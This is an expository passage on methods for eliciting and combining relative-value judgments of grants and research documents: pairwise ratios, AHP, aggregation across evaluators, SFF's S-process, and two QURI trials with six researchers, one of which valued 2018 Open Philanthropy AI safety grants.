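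The organiser can ask the evaluator to resolve the conflict. Saaty, in *Decision-Making with the AHP*, finds the answer furthest from the fitted ratio and invites the evaluator to reconsider it. In his example, a family choosing a house had judged the neighbourhood to be 6 times as important as the condition of the building, while their other answers implied that it was only about half as important. Saaty would ask the family to move their answer towards one half as far as they honestly could. If they stood by the 6, he would go on to the next most inconsistent answer. With only three items, this method can't identify which answer is causing the conflict either, since all three differ from their fitted ratios by the same factor.

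### Giving precise answers more weight

When evaluators give ranges, the organiser can give more weight to the more confident answers. Suppose the three original answers were "2 to 8" for A over B, "2.5 to 10" for B over C and "5 to 500" for A over C. The midpoints on the log scale are still 4, 5 and 50, but the evaluator is much less sure of the last one. To convert a 90% interval into a standard deviation on the log scale, the organiser divides the upper end by the lower end, takes the natural logarithm and divides that by 3.29. The standard deviations here are 0.42, 0.42 and 1.40.

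Moss proposes weighted least squares with weights of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of an answer's error. His model of the errors implies that the weight on each squared error should instead be 1/σ², the standard inverse-variance weight. Dividing each answer's equation by its σ gives all the errors the same standard deviation, and squaring then divides each squared error by σ². Moss's 1/σ is correct as a multiplier applied before squaring, but Bozóki and Tsyganok's formula and standard regression software apply the weight to the squared error, where it should be 1/σ².

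The choice of weights changes the result substantially. Without weights, A is worth 36.8 times C. Weighting the squared errors by 1/σ reduces this to 28.2, and the correct weighting, 1/σ², reduces it to 23.0, close to the 20 implied by the two confident answers.

Moss's model also includes a constant that indicates whether the ranges are wide enough. A constant above 1 means the answers conflict more than their ranges imply they should, so the evaluator is overconfident. In this example the constant is 0.6, which gives no sign of overconfidence, but it too rests on a single check.

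These weights make sense only if a range shows how unsure the evaluator is of the judgment, not how widely the grant's possible outcomes vary. So a funder who wants ranges of outcomes for value-of-information calculations should not use the same ranges as weights.

### Saaty's eigenvector

Saaty's analytic hierarchy process starts from the same ratios, arranged in a square table with reciprocals below the diagonal.

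| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 4 | 50 |
| **B** | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| **C** | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 |

The method chooses weights so that every row of the table meets the same condition. Each entry in a row is multiplied by the weight of the item in that column, and the sum of these products must be the same multiple of the row item's own weight in every row. Weights of 36.8, 6.8 and 1 satisfy this. For A, the sum is 36.8 + 27.1 + 50, or about 114, which is 3.09 times A's weight of 36.8. The other two rows also give 3.09. In linear algebra, the weights are the table's principal eigenvector and 3.09 is its principal eigenvalue.

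Least squares gave the same weights. The two methods always agree with three items but can differ with four or more. In the four-grant example, the eigenvector method makes A worth 32.0 times as much as C, while least squares gives 31.6. After the slip of 2,000, the ratios are 328 and 200, so the eigenvector method is even more sensitive to an extreme answer.

If the answers are consistent, the eigenvalue equals the number of items. Saaty's consistency index is the amount by which the eigenvalue exceeds the number of items, divided by the number of items minus one. For the table above, it is 0.047. The consistency ratio divides this index by its average over many tables filled with random values from the 1 to 9 scale and their reciprocals. Saaty (1990), in *How to make a decision*, accepts a ratio of about 10% or less and otherwise tries to improve the judgments.

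Saaty defends the eigenvector by arguing that a good set of weights must reproduce itself in this way, and that the eigenvector uses indirect comparisons as well as direct ones. His argument applies to answers that are nearly consistent, and he wants larger conflicts fixed first.

Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, describe five weaknesses of the eigenvector method that the geometric mean avoids. One is that the result can depend on whether the evaluator is asked how many times better or how many times worse each item is. In an example with four items, the eigenvector method rates the fourth item better than the first when the question is "how many times better", but worse than the first when it is "how many times worse". Another weakness is that raising an answer in an item's favour can lower its rank, although in simulations this happened in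 only about 2% of heavily inconsistent tables and never when the consistency ratio was below 0.2. Bozóki and Csató concede that nobody knows how often such faults matter in practice. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) finds no universal agreement on the best method, but cites numerous studies that favour the geometric mean. The geometric mean is also simpler, so there is little reason to prefer the eigenvector method for grants.

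The consistency ratio suits QURI's data even less well. Saaty's scale stops at 9, so an evaluator who holds that A is worth 4 times B and B is worth 5 times C can't give the consistent answer of 20 for A against C. *Consistency of decision-maker in pairwise-comparisons* criticizes the scale in general for the same reason. QURI's evaluators could answer 1,000, and the ratio's benchmark, built from random numbers up to 9, is a poor guide to whether such answers are acceptably consistent.

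The benchmark also depends on how many comparisons are missing, and merge sort skips many. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) gives an example with four items and four of the six possible answers. A chain of three answers implies that the first item is worth 16 times the last, but the direct answer is 5 times. The usual benchmark for four items gives a consistency ratio of 3%. Adjusting it for the two missing answers raises the ratio to 9%, and adjusting for which two are missing raises it to 11%, so the same answers pass with the first two benchmarks and fail with the third. The residual standard deviation doesn't need a benchmark. For these answers it gives a typical error of a factor of 1.8, and the organiser can decide whether that is good enough for the decision.

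### What is lost by using only wins

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that A beats B is A's rating divided by the sum of both ratings. If A's rating is 4 times B's, A should win 80% of the time. The logarithm of A's odds of winning is A's log rating minus B's, so the equation has the same form as Moss's, with the odds in place of the stated multiple. The model assumes that each item has a single rating that explains its chances against every opponent, and that the choices are independent.

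In the three-grant example, the method uses only the fact that A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, so answers of 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1 would have produced the same data as 4, 5 and 50. The conflict between the ratios also disappears, because all three wins fit the order A, B, C.

These wins also don't give finite ratings, because A never lost. Researchers who use win counts have to work around this problem. Csató and Bozóki describe a ranking of tennis players based on the ratio of wins between each pair. When one player had won every match against another, one version set the ratio to the number of wins plus two. A 5–0 record counted as 7 and a 10–0 record as 12, so the apparent gap between two players depended partly on how often they had met.

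Even finite ratings would have the same weakness as Thurstone's scale. They measure how reliably an evaluator prefers one grant to another, not how many times better it is. An evaluator who is certain that A is 10% better would choose it every time.

One advantage of the model over ratio judgments is that exaggeration can't affect it. An evaluator who means 5 but says 50 still records the same win. The model works best with many noisy contests between items of similar quality, which one evaluator going through a list of grants once doesn't provide. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the model's most notable applications.

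## How are several evaluators' judgments combined into one ranking?

Ana judges grant A to be worth 10 times grant B. Ben judges it to be worth 0.2 times B, so he thinks B is worth five times as much as A. If B is the unit, the arithmetic mean of their answers makes A worth 5.1 times B, but if A is the unit, it makes B worth 2.55 times A. The geometric mean makes A worth about 1.4 times B whichever unit the organiser chooses.

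A comes out ahead only because Ana favours it by a factor of 10, while Ben favours B by a factor of 5. Their answers are a factor of 50 apart, and with only two evaluators the standard error (the typical error of an average) is a factor of 7. An organiser who publishes the combined ratio of 1.4 without the spread would make a near-total disagreement look like a mild preference for A.

### Putting evaluators on one footing

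In the trial on research documents, Sempere set one document's value to 1 on every researcher's scale, then took the geometric mean of the six values for each other document. As the reference, he chose a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it, because the paper seemed very good and was near the middle of the list in value.

Evaluators who share a reference item use the same unit, but one who thinks the items differ enormously still moves the geometric mean more than one who thinks they are similar. In that trial, Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude and Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6.

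One commenter proposed converting each value to a z-score by subtracting the evaluator's average and dividing by the evaluator's standard deviation. Sempere replied that for the next version he was converting each value into a share of the evaluator's total, so that every evaluator's values added up to 100%.

The two methods can rank the same grants in opposite orders. Say Ana and Ben now agree that A is worth 10 times C and B is worth 2 times C. Clara, a third evaluator, thinks A is worth 100 times C and B is worth 10,000 times C.

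| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, with C as the reference item | 21.5 | 34.2 | 1 |
| Average share of total value | 51.6% | 43.3% | 5.1% |
| Average z-score on the log scale | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.10 |

The geometric mean ranks B first, although two of the three evaluators think A is worth five times as much, because Clara's factor of 100 in favour of B outweighs their two factors of 5. Using a different reference item would not change the ratios, but it would change where the disagreement appears. The reference item's value is fixed at 1 for every evaluator, so any disagreement about it shows up in the values of all the other items.

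Shares limit Clara's influence. She gives B 99% of her total and couldn't add much to that by going to a million. But her opinion of the other two grants almost disappears. She thinks A is worth 100 times C, yet the averaged shares make it 10.1 times C, practically Ana and Ben's figure. If she cut her value for C a hundredfold, its average share would still be 5.1%, while its geometric mean would fall by a factor of 4.6. With shares, one evaluator can promote a grant but can hardly demote it. (The shares have to go into an arithmetic mean for any of this to happen. Their geometric mean has the same ratios as the first row of the table.)

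Z-scores give all three evaluators the same spread, but the results aren't multiples and can't be divided by cost. To turn them back into multiples, the organiser has to pick a spread. With the average of the three evaluators' spreads, A is worth 3.8 times B; with Ana and Ben's, it is worth 2.0 times B. The commenter's formula also used the values themselves instead of their logarithms, which works badly on a scale like Clara's. Her A and C would get nearly equal scores, −0.70 and −0.72, even though she values them a factor of 100 apart. Another comment suggested taking logarithms first.

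Whether to equalise the spreads depends on why Clara's is so wide. If an evaluator perceives every ratio as its square root, their log values are half as far apart as they should be, and z-scores correct this. But Clara may have good reasons for her wide spread, and z-scores would shrink it whether or not she was exaggerating. A commenter on the trial, for example, defended a gap of eleven orders of magnitude between a wiki stub and the book *Superintelligence*, on the grounds that the stub had a hundred thousand times fewer readers, concerned an issue a thousand times less important and made a thousandth as many new points.

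A few comparisons with known answers, like Saaty's city distances, would help show which evaluators stretch or compress their ratios. The organiser can also recompute the ranking leaving out each evaluator in turn. Without Clara, A is rated 5 times as valuable as B, so B's first place depends on her judgments.

### The mixed-effects model

Averaging finished scales ignores how firmly each one rests on the evaluator's answers. Moss instead fits all the answers from all the evaluators at once:

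log(stated ratio of i to j) = (b_i + u_i) − (b_j + u_j) + error

b_i is the logarithm of item i's common value, and u_i is this evaluator's departure from b_i. The model assumes the departures follow a bell curve centred on zero. The error is the noise in a single answer, as in the fit for one person. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because it contains fixed quantities (the b's) and random ones (the u's).

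Separating evaluators' real differences of opinion from the noise in their answers shows what collecting more data would achieve. Suppose evaluators' real opinions of the ratio between two grants typically differ from the common value by a factor of 5, and each answer adds noise of a factor of 2.5.

- Six evaluators who answer once each give an average with a standard error of a factor of 2.1.
- If the same six answer four times each, the standard error falls only to 2.0.
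- If 24 evaluators answer once each, it falls to 1.5.

Asking each evaluator more questions reduces only the noise in their answers, so once the evaluators are fairly consistent, the organiser should look for more evaluators instead. An ordinary regression on the pooled answers treats 24 answers from six people as if they came from 24 people, so it would give a standard error of 1.5 instead of the correct 2.0.

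Moss applied the model to the six researchers' answers. Leech's answers alone give a 95% confidence interval of 135 to 150,222 for the value of Shannon's paper relative to the Goodhart paper, the reference item. The combined interval is 44 to 10,740 if the model treats an evaluator's departures on different documents as unrelated, and 68 to 9,602 if it allows them to be correlated, so that someone who overrates one theoretical paper may overrate the others too.

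Even these wide intervals are probably too narrow. For both fits, the software warned that it had estimated almost no variation in at least one direction, which usually means there are too few data for the model. This is unsurprising for the correlated version, which has to estimate 105 variances and covariances from six people. Moss couldn't tell whether the correlated version's narrower interval was real or an artefact. His intervals also rely on a large-sample approximation. If nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between the six evaluators, the usual small-sample correction would widen the interval of 44–10,740 to roughly 19–25,000.

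The model also assumes everyone's answers are equally noisy, but a few extreme answers had raised Leech's typical error to a factor of about 9. Moss himself thought the level of uncertainty was wrong and that giving each item its own error might help.

The intervals describe uncertainty about the average opinion of people like these six. They don't predict what a seventh person would say. In the example with a factor of 5, a seventh evaluator's real opinion would typically differ from the average of the first six by about a factor of 6. The intervals also don't cover errors that the evaluators share. If all six overrate theoretical work because they read the same blogs, the model includes that error in the common value. And if some of them estimated counterfactual value while others estimated total value, the common value mixes the two.

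### Harmful and worthless grants

Ratios can't properly represent grants that did harm, for example by speeding up a dangerous line of research. If A is worth 2 and B is worth −1, the ratio of A to B is −2, but it is also −2 if A is worth −2 and B is worth 1. Two harmful grants worth −5 and −1 have a ratio of 5, the same as two good ones worth 5 and 1.

The geometric mean also fails when some values are negative. If two evaluators value a grant at 4 and −1, the product is −4, which has no real square root. With three evaluators, the failure is easier to miss. Values of −2, −3 and 4 multiply to 24, whose cube root is 2.9, so a grant that two of the three consider harmful is rated nearly three times as valuable as the reference item.

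Sempere ran into this problem in the trial on the 2018 grants. He had not allowed for negative estimates, and they badly distorted the combined distributions, particularly for grants with both positive and negative estimates. Even after a discussion, one participant's range for a single grant was −16 to 54, which a lognormal distribution cannot describe because it covers only positive values. On this scale, all nine grants together were worth about 100.

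Values close to zero can distort the geometric mean even when no evaluator suspects harm. Suppose two evaluators value a grant at 50 and 80, and a third thinks it achieved almost nothing. The geometric mean is 1.6 if the third evaluator enters 0.001, 0.34 if the entry is 0.00001, and 0 if it is 0. No funder would care about the difference between those three entries, yet it determines whether the grant ranks above the reference item, which is valued at 1. The arithmetic mean is 43.3 in all three cases. The problem is worse when the near-worthless grant is the reference item, because the other grants' values are then multiples of almost nothing and become huge.

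Medians can be used when some values are negative, but they don't reflect how negative the lowest value is. For example, −1, 4 and 5 have the same median as −1,000, 4 and 5. Sempere called medians a "pretty terrible aggregation method".

To fix this, Sempere mixed the evaluators' distributions instead of averaging their means. If one evaluator thinks a grant is worth 2 to 8 and another thinks it is worth −3 to −1, the mixture gives each view a 50% chance, so the grant has about an even chance of being harmful and a mean value of about 1.3. He found this somewhat computationally intensive. Mixing also brings back Ana and Ben's original problem, because the mean of a mixture is the arithmetic mean of the evaluators' means, so it depends on the unit.

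Converting each evaluator's values to shares of that evaluator's total puts them on a common scale before they are combined. This works poorly when an evaluator's positive and negative values nearly cancel out, because dividing by a total close to zero makes the shares very large. For example, values of 10, −9 and 1 add up to 2, so their shares are 500%, −450% and 50%. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values, which is 20, gives 50%, −45% and 5% instead.

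A more thorough fix is to store each evaluator's values jointly and calculate ratios only when someone needs them. Suppose an evaluator thinks a research agenda has an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, grant A is worth 10 and grant B is worth 8. If it isn't, both grants do harm and are worth −2 and −1.6. The ratio is 1.25 in both cases, so it doesn't show that the grants could do harm. Separate ranges of −2 to 10 and −1.6 to 8 show the possible harm, but not that the two grants succeed or fail together. The joint values show both, and they average 4 for A and 3.2 for B. But evaluators then have to state values in some unit and decide where zero lies, and much of the appeal of asking for ratios was that they didn't need a unit.

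### When averaging is the wrong operation

The geometric mean makes sense if the evaluators are all measuring the same thing and their errors are multiplicative. It can mislead when they disagree about how the world works. Suppose two evaluators agree that a seminar series is worth 30. One thinks a research grant rests on a sound idea and is worth 100, while the other thinks the idea is mistaken and the grant is worth 1. The geometric mean values the research grant at 10, below the seminars. But if the funder thinks each evaluator is equally likely to be right, the grant's expected value is 50.5, which makes it the better choice. The arithmetic mean works here because the evaluators agree on the value of the seminars, which gives them a common unit.

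Evaluators may also have different values. If one cares mostly about preventing extinction and another about people alive today, there is no true ratio between their answers for an average to estimate. The average is more like a vote, and it depends on whom the organiser invited. Inviting more people makes it more precise but not more correct. A funder with a view of its own would do better with a separate ranking for each set of values.

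Equal weights are also wrong when one evaluator knows much more than the rest. Suppose a specialist whose typical error is a factor of 1.5 judges A to be worth 2 times B, while three generalists whose typical error is a factor of 6 all say 20. The plain geometric mean is 11. If the errors are independent, inverse-variance weighting gives the specialist 87% of the weight and produces a result of 2.7. The right weights are hard to find, and they can't be inferred from an evaluator's consistency. Sempere suggested as an alternative that one central authority think hard about the projects and produce more coherent comparisons, which in effect gives that authority all the weight.

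### How the S-process avoids averaging

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) combines judgments of much the same kind of grant, mostly without averaging them. Its evaluators, called recommenders, advise Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on where to give. In 2025, twelve of them took part in a round that recommended $34.33 million, about $29 million of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

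SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. The recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money is useless, and the shape of the curve in between. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money, each to the applicant their curves favour most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves, and the algorithm runs again. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, and these curves determine how much money each recommender directs.

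This method can give very different results from averaging. Suppose one recommender values the first dollar to A at 100 and thinks B is worthless, while another thinks the reverse. Both value the first dollar to C at 60, and the value of each further dollar to a grant falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. If each recommender allocates $60,000, one gives it all to A, the other gives it all to B, and C gets nothing. If the organiser instead averaged their curves and spent the same $120,000, C would get $58,800 and the others $30,600 each. A geometric mean would give A and B nothing, because each is worthless to one of the recommenders.

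Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the system deliberately favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion. This is a good rule if an enthusiast often knows something the others have missed, but it also rewards overestimates. If twelve people judge the same grant with independent errors of a factor of 2.5, the highest estimate will typically be about 4.5 times too high. The recommenders' discussions may correct some of this error.

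The arithmetic still works when a grant is harmful, but a recommender who thinks a grant is harmful can't veto it. They can only try to persuade its supporters or publicly disown the recommendation afterwards. In 2025, at least two recommenders disowned the recommendation for Ovelle Bio, which still came to $667,000.

The S-process needs no common scale, because a recommender's numbers affect only how that recommender's own share of the money is spent, so multiplying them all by a thousand changes nothing. Scale began to matter in 2024, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes this average as equally weighted. For 2025, SFF specified that the weights give each recommender equal influence. The simulated recommender accounted for $1.69 million of the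 $19.01 million recommended in 2024 and $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the money each time.

Its choices in 2025 were quite different from those of some real recommenders. It gave $676,000 to FAR AI, a research nonprofit that got $243,000 from all the other recommenders combined. It gave nothing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which got $1,561,000 from the three recommenders in a track devoted to freedom. This doesn't prove that the average opinion of the institute was low, since giving an applicant another dollar is worth less once others have funded that applicant.

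For the same reason, the final amounts are not a ranking of the organisations. An organisation that gets $1 million may be larger than one that gets $100,000 but no better. The curves are more informative than the totals, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can reuse them for a different budget. After the 2025 round, SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* used them to work out where another $5 million should go. QURI's ratios aren't enough for this, because they measure the value of a whole grant but not how quickly the value of extra money falls.

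## How closely did six researchers agree on the value of fifteen research documents?

Sempere published the results of the first trial in March 2022. Six researchers from the effective altruism movement took part: Ozzie Gooen, Gavin Leech, Fin Moorhouse, Jaime Sevilla, Misha Yagudin and Linch Zhang. Each spent one to two hours comparing fifteen documents in QURI's app. The documents ranged from a forum comment about setting up a charity to Shannon's 1948 paper on information theory. The others included a wiki stub, a forum post about fires in coal seams, a research institute's agenda and two well-known books. The reference item was the paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

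The six researchers ranked the documents in a fairly similar order but disagreed about how much more valuable one was than another. Leech's and Sevilla's answers on three famous works are a good example.

| Ratio | Leech | Sevilla |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's paper over *Superintelligence* | 10 | 1,000 |
| Shannon's paper over *Thinking, Fast and Slow* | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| *Superintelligence* over *Thinking, Fast and Slow* | 10,000 | 1.1 |

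(Leech never compared the two books directly, but two separate chains of his answers both give 10,000.)

Sevilla and Leech both ranked Shannon first, *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI) second and Kahneman's book third. Sevilla thought the two books were nearly equal. In his view, *Superintelligence* had made AI safety prominent, Kahneman's book had brought cognitive science to many readers, and large parts of both were out of date. Leech thought *Superintelligence* and the interviews around it had transformed their field. The two men's ratios for the books differ by a factor of about 9,000, but a plain ranking would show no disagreement.

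The range from an evaluator's least valuable document to their most valuable, out of all fifteen, averaged 7.6 orders of magnitude across the six evaluators. Moorhouse's range was 5.1, so he valued his top document about 130,000 times as much as his bottom one, while Leech's was 12.6, a ratio of about 4 trillion. Sempere found this difference in range particularly worrying.

Some of Leech's range comes from the way Sempere averaged chains of answers. Leech judged the Goodhart paper to be worth 10,000 times the coal seam post. But he also rated the post equal to a model of how philanthropists should spread their spending over time, and the Goodhart paper worth only 10 times that model. Those two answers imply that the paper is worth 10 times the post, which is 1,000 times less than his direct answer. The direct answer lies on 45 of the 107 rising chains that connect the forum comment to the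 Goodhart paper. If he had answered 10 instead, his range would have been 11.4 orders of magnitude. Least squares uses each answer only once, and the estimates Moss got with it span about 9 orders of magnitude.

The evaluators did rank a few documents differently. Zhang gave a high value to his own forum post about useful starting probabilities, which Yagudin thought had little value. Zhang valued another piece he had written less than most of the others did, which is some evidence against a bias toward his own work. Moorhouse valued a database of organisations more than the others did.

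They also disagreed about *Reversals in Psychology*, a list on Leech's website of well-known findings that later studies failed to support. Sevilla judged it worth twice as much as the Goodhart paper because it had reached more people. Leech's answers implied it was worth roughly a thousandth as much as that paper. He credited it with "cleaning up 10,000 people's brains a bit" but thought the spending model dealt with a far more important topic.

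### Conflicts within one person's answers

Sempere used four documents from Yagudin's list to show how inconsistent one person could be. Yagudin valued the first at 2 times the second, the second at 100 times the third, and the third at 2 times the fourth. The first should therefore be worth 400 times the fourth, but when the app showed him those two together, he answered 33, lower by a factor of 12.

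This mismatch is ordinary for someone whose answers are as noisy as Yagudin's, though it looks like a serious lapse. In an October 2022 reanalysis, Moss estimated Yagudin's typical error at a factor of 2.4. The loop combines the errors of four answers, so the typical mismatch is a factor of 5.7, and about one such loop in seven would have a mismatch of 12 or more.

The table gives each evaluator's inconsistency and, for comparison, their average agreement with the other five on a measure where 1 is perfect.

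| Evaluator | Residual standard deviation | Typical error (factor) | Average agreement with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla | 0.86 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Yagudin | 0.87 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Zhang | 0.87 | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| Gooen | 0.93 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Moorhouse | 1.04 | 2.8 | 0.51 |
| Leech | 2.22 | 9.2 | 0.68 |

Leech has by far the worst score, despite trying to be consistent. Moss singled out two of the outliers behind it. In one, Leech valued the Goodhart paper at 10,000 times the coal seam post. In the other, he valued the spending model at 1,000 times Kahneman's book, though he had rated the book equal to Zhang's essay on motivated reasoning and put the model at only 5 times the essay.

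When Moss removed four of Leech's answers, the residual standard deviation fell from 2.22 (a factor of 9) to 0.87 (a factor of 2.4), which is in line with the other evaluators. This comparison is somewhat biased in Leech's favor, because the others kept their worst answers and would also have improved without them, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it. Most of Leech's answers were about as consistent with each other as anyone's, apart from a few that were very far off.

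Moorhouse agreed least with the other researchers, but his answers were only slightly noisier than average, so his disagreement is mostly a real difference of opinion.

### Why Sempere was worried and Moss was impressed

Moss measured agreement with Lin's concordance coefficient, applied to the logarithms of the fitted values. For two evaluators, the coefficient is:

2 × covariance ÷ (first variance + second variance + squared difference between the two means)

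The coefficient equals 1 only if both evaluators give every document the same value. If one evaluator's gaps between documents on the log scale are all half as large as the other's, the coefficient is at most 0.8, even though both evaluators rank the documents in the same order.

A version of the coefficient for several evaluators gave 0.70 for the six, and Moss wrote that he was impressed. For individual pairs, the coefficient ranged from 0.40 for Moorhouse and Leech to 0.91 for Leech and Yagudin. The five pairs that include Moorhouse average 0.51, and the other ten average 0.77. Moorhouse's narrow range explains only part of this gap. Their ranges suggest that Leech's values were 2.5 times as spread out as Moorhouse's, but that difference alone would lower the pair's coefficient only to about 0.7.

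Sempere drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same answers because he looked at the multiples, which often differed by orders of magnitude between researchers. Concordance compares that disagreement with the spread in the documents' values, which is very wide for a list that includes both a wiki stub and the founding paper of information theory.

Suppose each evaluator's fifteen values have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (Leech's was about 2.4). A concordance of 0.70 means that 30% of the variance comes from disagreement and noise, which is a standard deviation of 1.1 orders of magnitude for each document. One evaluator's ratio between two documents would typically differ from the group's by a factor of 35. Leech and Sevilla have a concordance of 0.72, even though they were 9,000-fold apart on the two books.

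So the six sorted the documents well but were poor at estimating how many times better one was than another. Their sorting would be enough for a funder who only wants to drop the weakest proposals, but in a comparison of value per dollar, a 35-fold error would be much larger than the difference in cost between most grants.

Both measures of disagreement have a flaw. For each document, Sempere divided the standard deviation of the six values by their geometric mean, which exaggerates high outliers. If five evaluators give a value of 1 and the sixth gives 100, the result is about 19. If the sixth gives 0.01 instead, the result is about 0.9, although 0.01 and 100 are equally far from 1 on a log scale.

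Moss's figure is flawed because it depends on the reference item. Disagreement about the Goodhart paper lowers the coefficient even if an evaluator's ratios among the other documents match everyone else's. Shifting each evaluator's log values to average zero would remove this effect and could only raise the coefficient, so 0.70 is, if anything, too low as a measure of agreement about ratios.

The trial settled little about how large the relative values are, as the estimates for Shannon's paper show. Leech's interval runs from 135 to about 150,000, a factor of 33 either side of the middle. The outliers cause much of that width. With a residual standard deviation of 0.87, the interval would shrink to a factor of roughly 4 or 5 either side.

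The group's interval runs from 44 to 10,740, a factor of 16 on either side of about 690. Removing a few stray answers would probably narrow it less here, because much of the width comes from differences between the six researchers.

### The participants' explanations

Sempere thought the evaluators would have been more consistent if they had spent longer on the task. That seems right for conflicts within one person's answers, but more time wouldn't necessarily have brought Moorhouse's answers closer to Leech's.

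"Value" also had no fixed meaning. Sevilla's notes on his answers show that he used several. He preferred some documents because they had reached more people, others because he had learned more from them, and the Goodhart paper because its progress was hard to replace. He also hadn't engaged with every document. When he compared the coal seam post with the spending model, he wrote that he had no idea which would be more useful to him if he engaged with them, but he put the model slightly ahead.

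Zhang's explanation is that the impact of research depends on specific events. Even the value of Shannon's paper could depend on whether getting information theory early led to more dangerous kinds of AI or to safer ones. The value of a blog post could depend on whether it drew a few particular people into effective altruism. Nobody can work out such things for fifteen documents in an hour or two, and some may be impossible to find out. Zhang acknowledged that this explanation might just be an excuse for his own orderings.

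Leech thought that most of the large disagreements came from missing facts. For example, an evaluator who had assumed that everyone who bought Kahneman's book read it might cut its value by a factor of 20 on learning that only 5% had (a hypothetical figure). On the log scale, that correction covers only about a third of the gap between Leech and Sevilla on the two books, so several such facts, or a difference in values, would be needed to explain the rest.

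He proposed that the evaluators discuss the documents they disagreed about most and then rate everything again. He expected more consensus afterwards, but warned that this would be less useful if some people were more persuasive or had higher status than others. Another commenter said that sharing opinions could make funding more conservative, because people give more weight to each other's criticism than praise. Leech suggested keeping the original ratings and using them to allocate some of the money. The size of the change in ratings would also show how fragile the first ones had been.

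### A unit of research value

Sempere had planned to turn the group's average into a unit of research value. He expected the ratings to be consistent enough for the average to be a good estimate of the true value. Forecasters could then have predicted how valuable this trusted group would find a new project, and funders could have paid for it accordingly.

The results made him doubt that any one evaluator's opinion, or the average, was good enough to build a forecasting system on. The interval for Shannon's paper was so wide that even if everyone agreed a new project was worth a thousandth of that paper, the project could be worth anywhere from 0.04 to 11 Goodhart papers. He decided to improve the questions and the way of combining the answers before building the system.

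He also guessed that funders in effective altruism are just as inconsistent and disagree just as widely. This matters because he expected the six evaluators to influence several million dollars of grants. But the trial is weak evidence about funders, who can investigate a proposal before they decide and rarely compare a wiki stub with a classic paper.

Noise could nevertheless cause more mistakes in real grantmaking, because the options may be much closer in value. Hauke Hillebrandt, commenting on the trial, cited an essay's argument that charities within one field probably differ by less than a factor of 5. If one grant is really worth twice as much as another, an evaluator whose typical error is a factor of 2.4 will prefer the wrong one about one time in five.

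Sempere suggested that a future trial use a procedure like the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. The evaluators would first resolve the conflicts in their own answers, then explain their estimates to each other, and the organiser would combine the answers at the end.

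## What happened when six researchers valued Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants?

Sempere followed roughly that plan in a second trial and published the results in September 2022. Six people valued nine grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI, first alone and then after an hour's discussion. Four of the six, Gooen, Leech, Sevilla and Yagudin, had taken part in the trial on research documents. The other two were Daniel Filan and someone who preferred to stay anonymous. Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted and who already knew something about AI safety and Open Philanthropy's grants, because anyone else would have needed too long to read up on both.

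The exercise covered every grant above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy's database listed for AI safety in 2018. By 2022, some of the grants' results were visible.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | AI safety research | $1,145,000 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | Support for doctoral students | $1,135,000 |
| Ought | General support | $525,000 |
| University of Oxford | Research on the global politics of AI | $429,770 |
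| Wilson Center | AI policy seminars | $400,000 |
| Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | Scholarships | about $159,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Retraining programme in AI safety | $150,000 |
| AI Impacts | General support | $100,000 |
| Stanford University | Research on the security of machine learning | $100,000 |

The total is about $4.14 million, but two of the amounts are uncertain. Sempere's list has no figure for the scholarships. Open Philanthropy estimated them at $159,000 over two years, with some uncertainty about future tuition costs and exchange rates. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* gives $1,245,000 for the fellowship, about 10% more than Sempere's figure. That difference hardly matters when evaluators' estimates are off by a factor of two or more.

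The trial took each participant two to three hours.

1. They spent 10 to 30 minutes reading about the grants and about what they had to estimate. Sempere had written a briefing that summarised all nine.
2. They spent 20 to 40 minutes valuing the grants twice, once with the utility function extractor and once with the tree of comparisons.
3. Sempere showed them the results of both methods, and they took 5 to 30 minutes to settle on a best guess.
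4. They discussed the grants for an hour, concentrating on those where they disagreed.
5. They gave a final estimate by dividing about 100 points among the grants, which took another 5 to 30 minutes.

Sevilla answered 20 questions in the extractor, and the tree needed nine more answers. At that rate, a participant had about a minute for each judgment.

### Two methods, two answers

The same participant often got incompatible values for a grant from the extractor and the tree. Sempere checked whether each participant's two 90% intervals for a grant overlapped. Five participants used both methods on nine grants, and he was very surprised that 19 of the 45 pairs of intervals did not overlap.

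Researcher 1 had six failures out of nine, researchers 3 and 4 had five each, researcher 2 had two, and researcher 5 had one. The Stanford grant had the most failures, four among the five participants, followed by Ought with three. Berkeley and the fellowship had one each, and the other five grants had two each.

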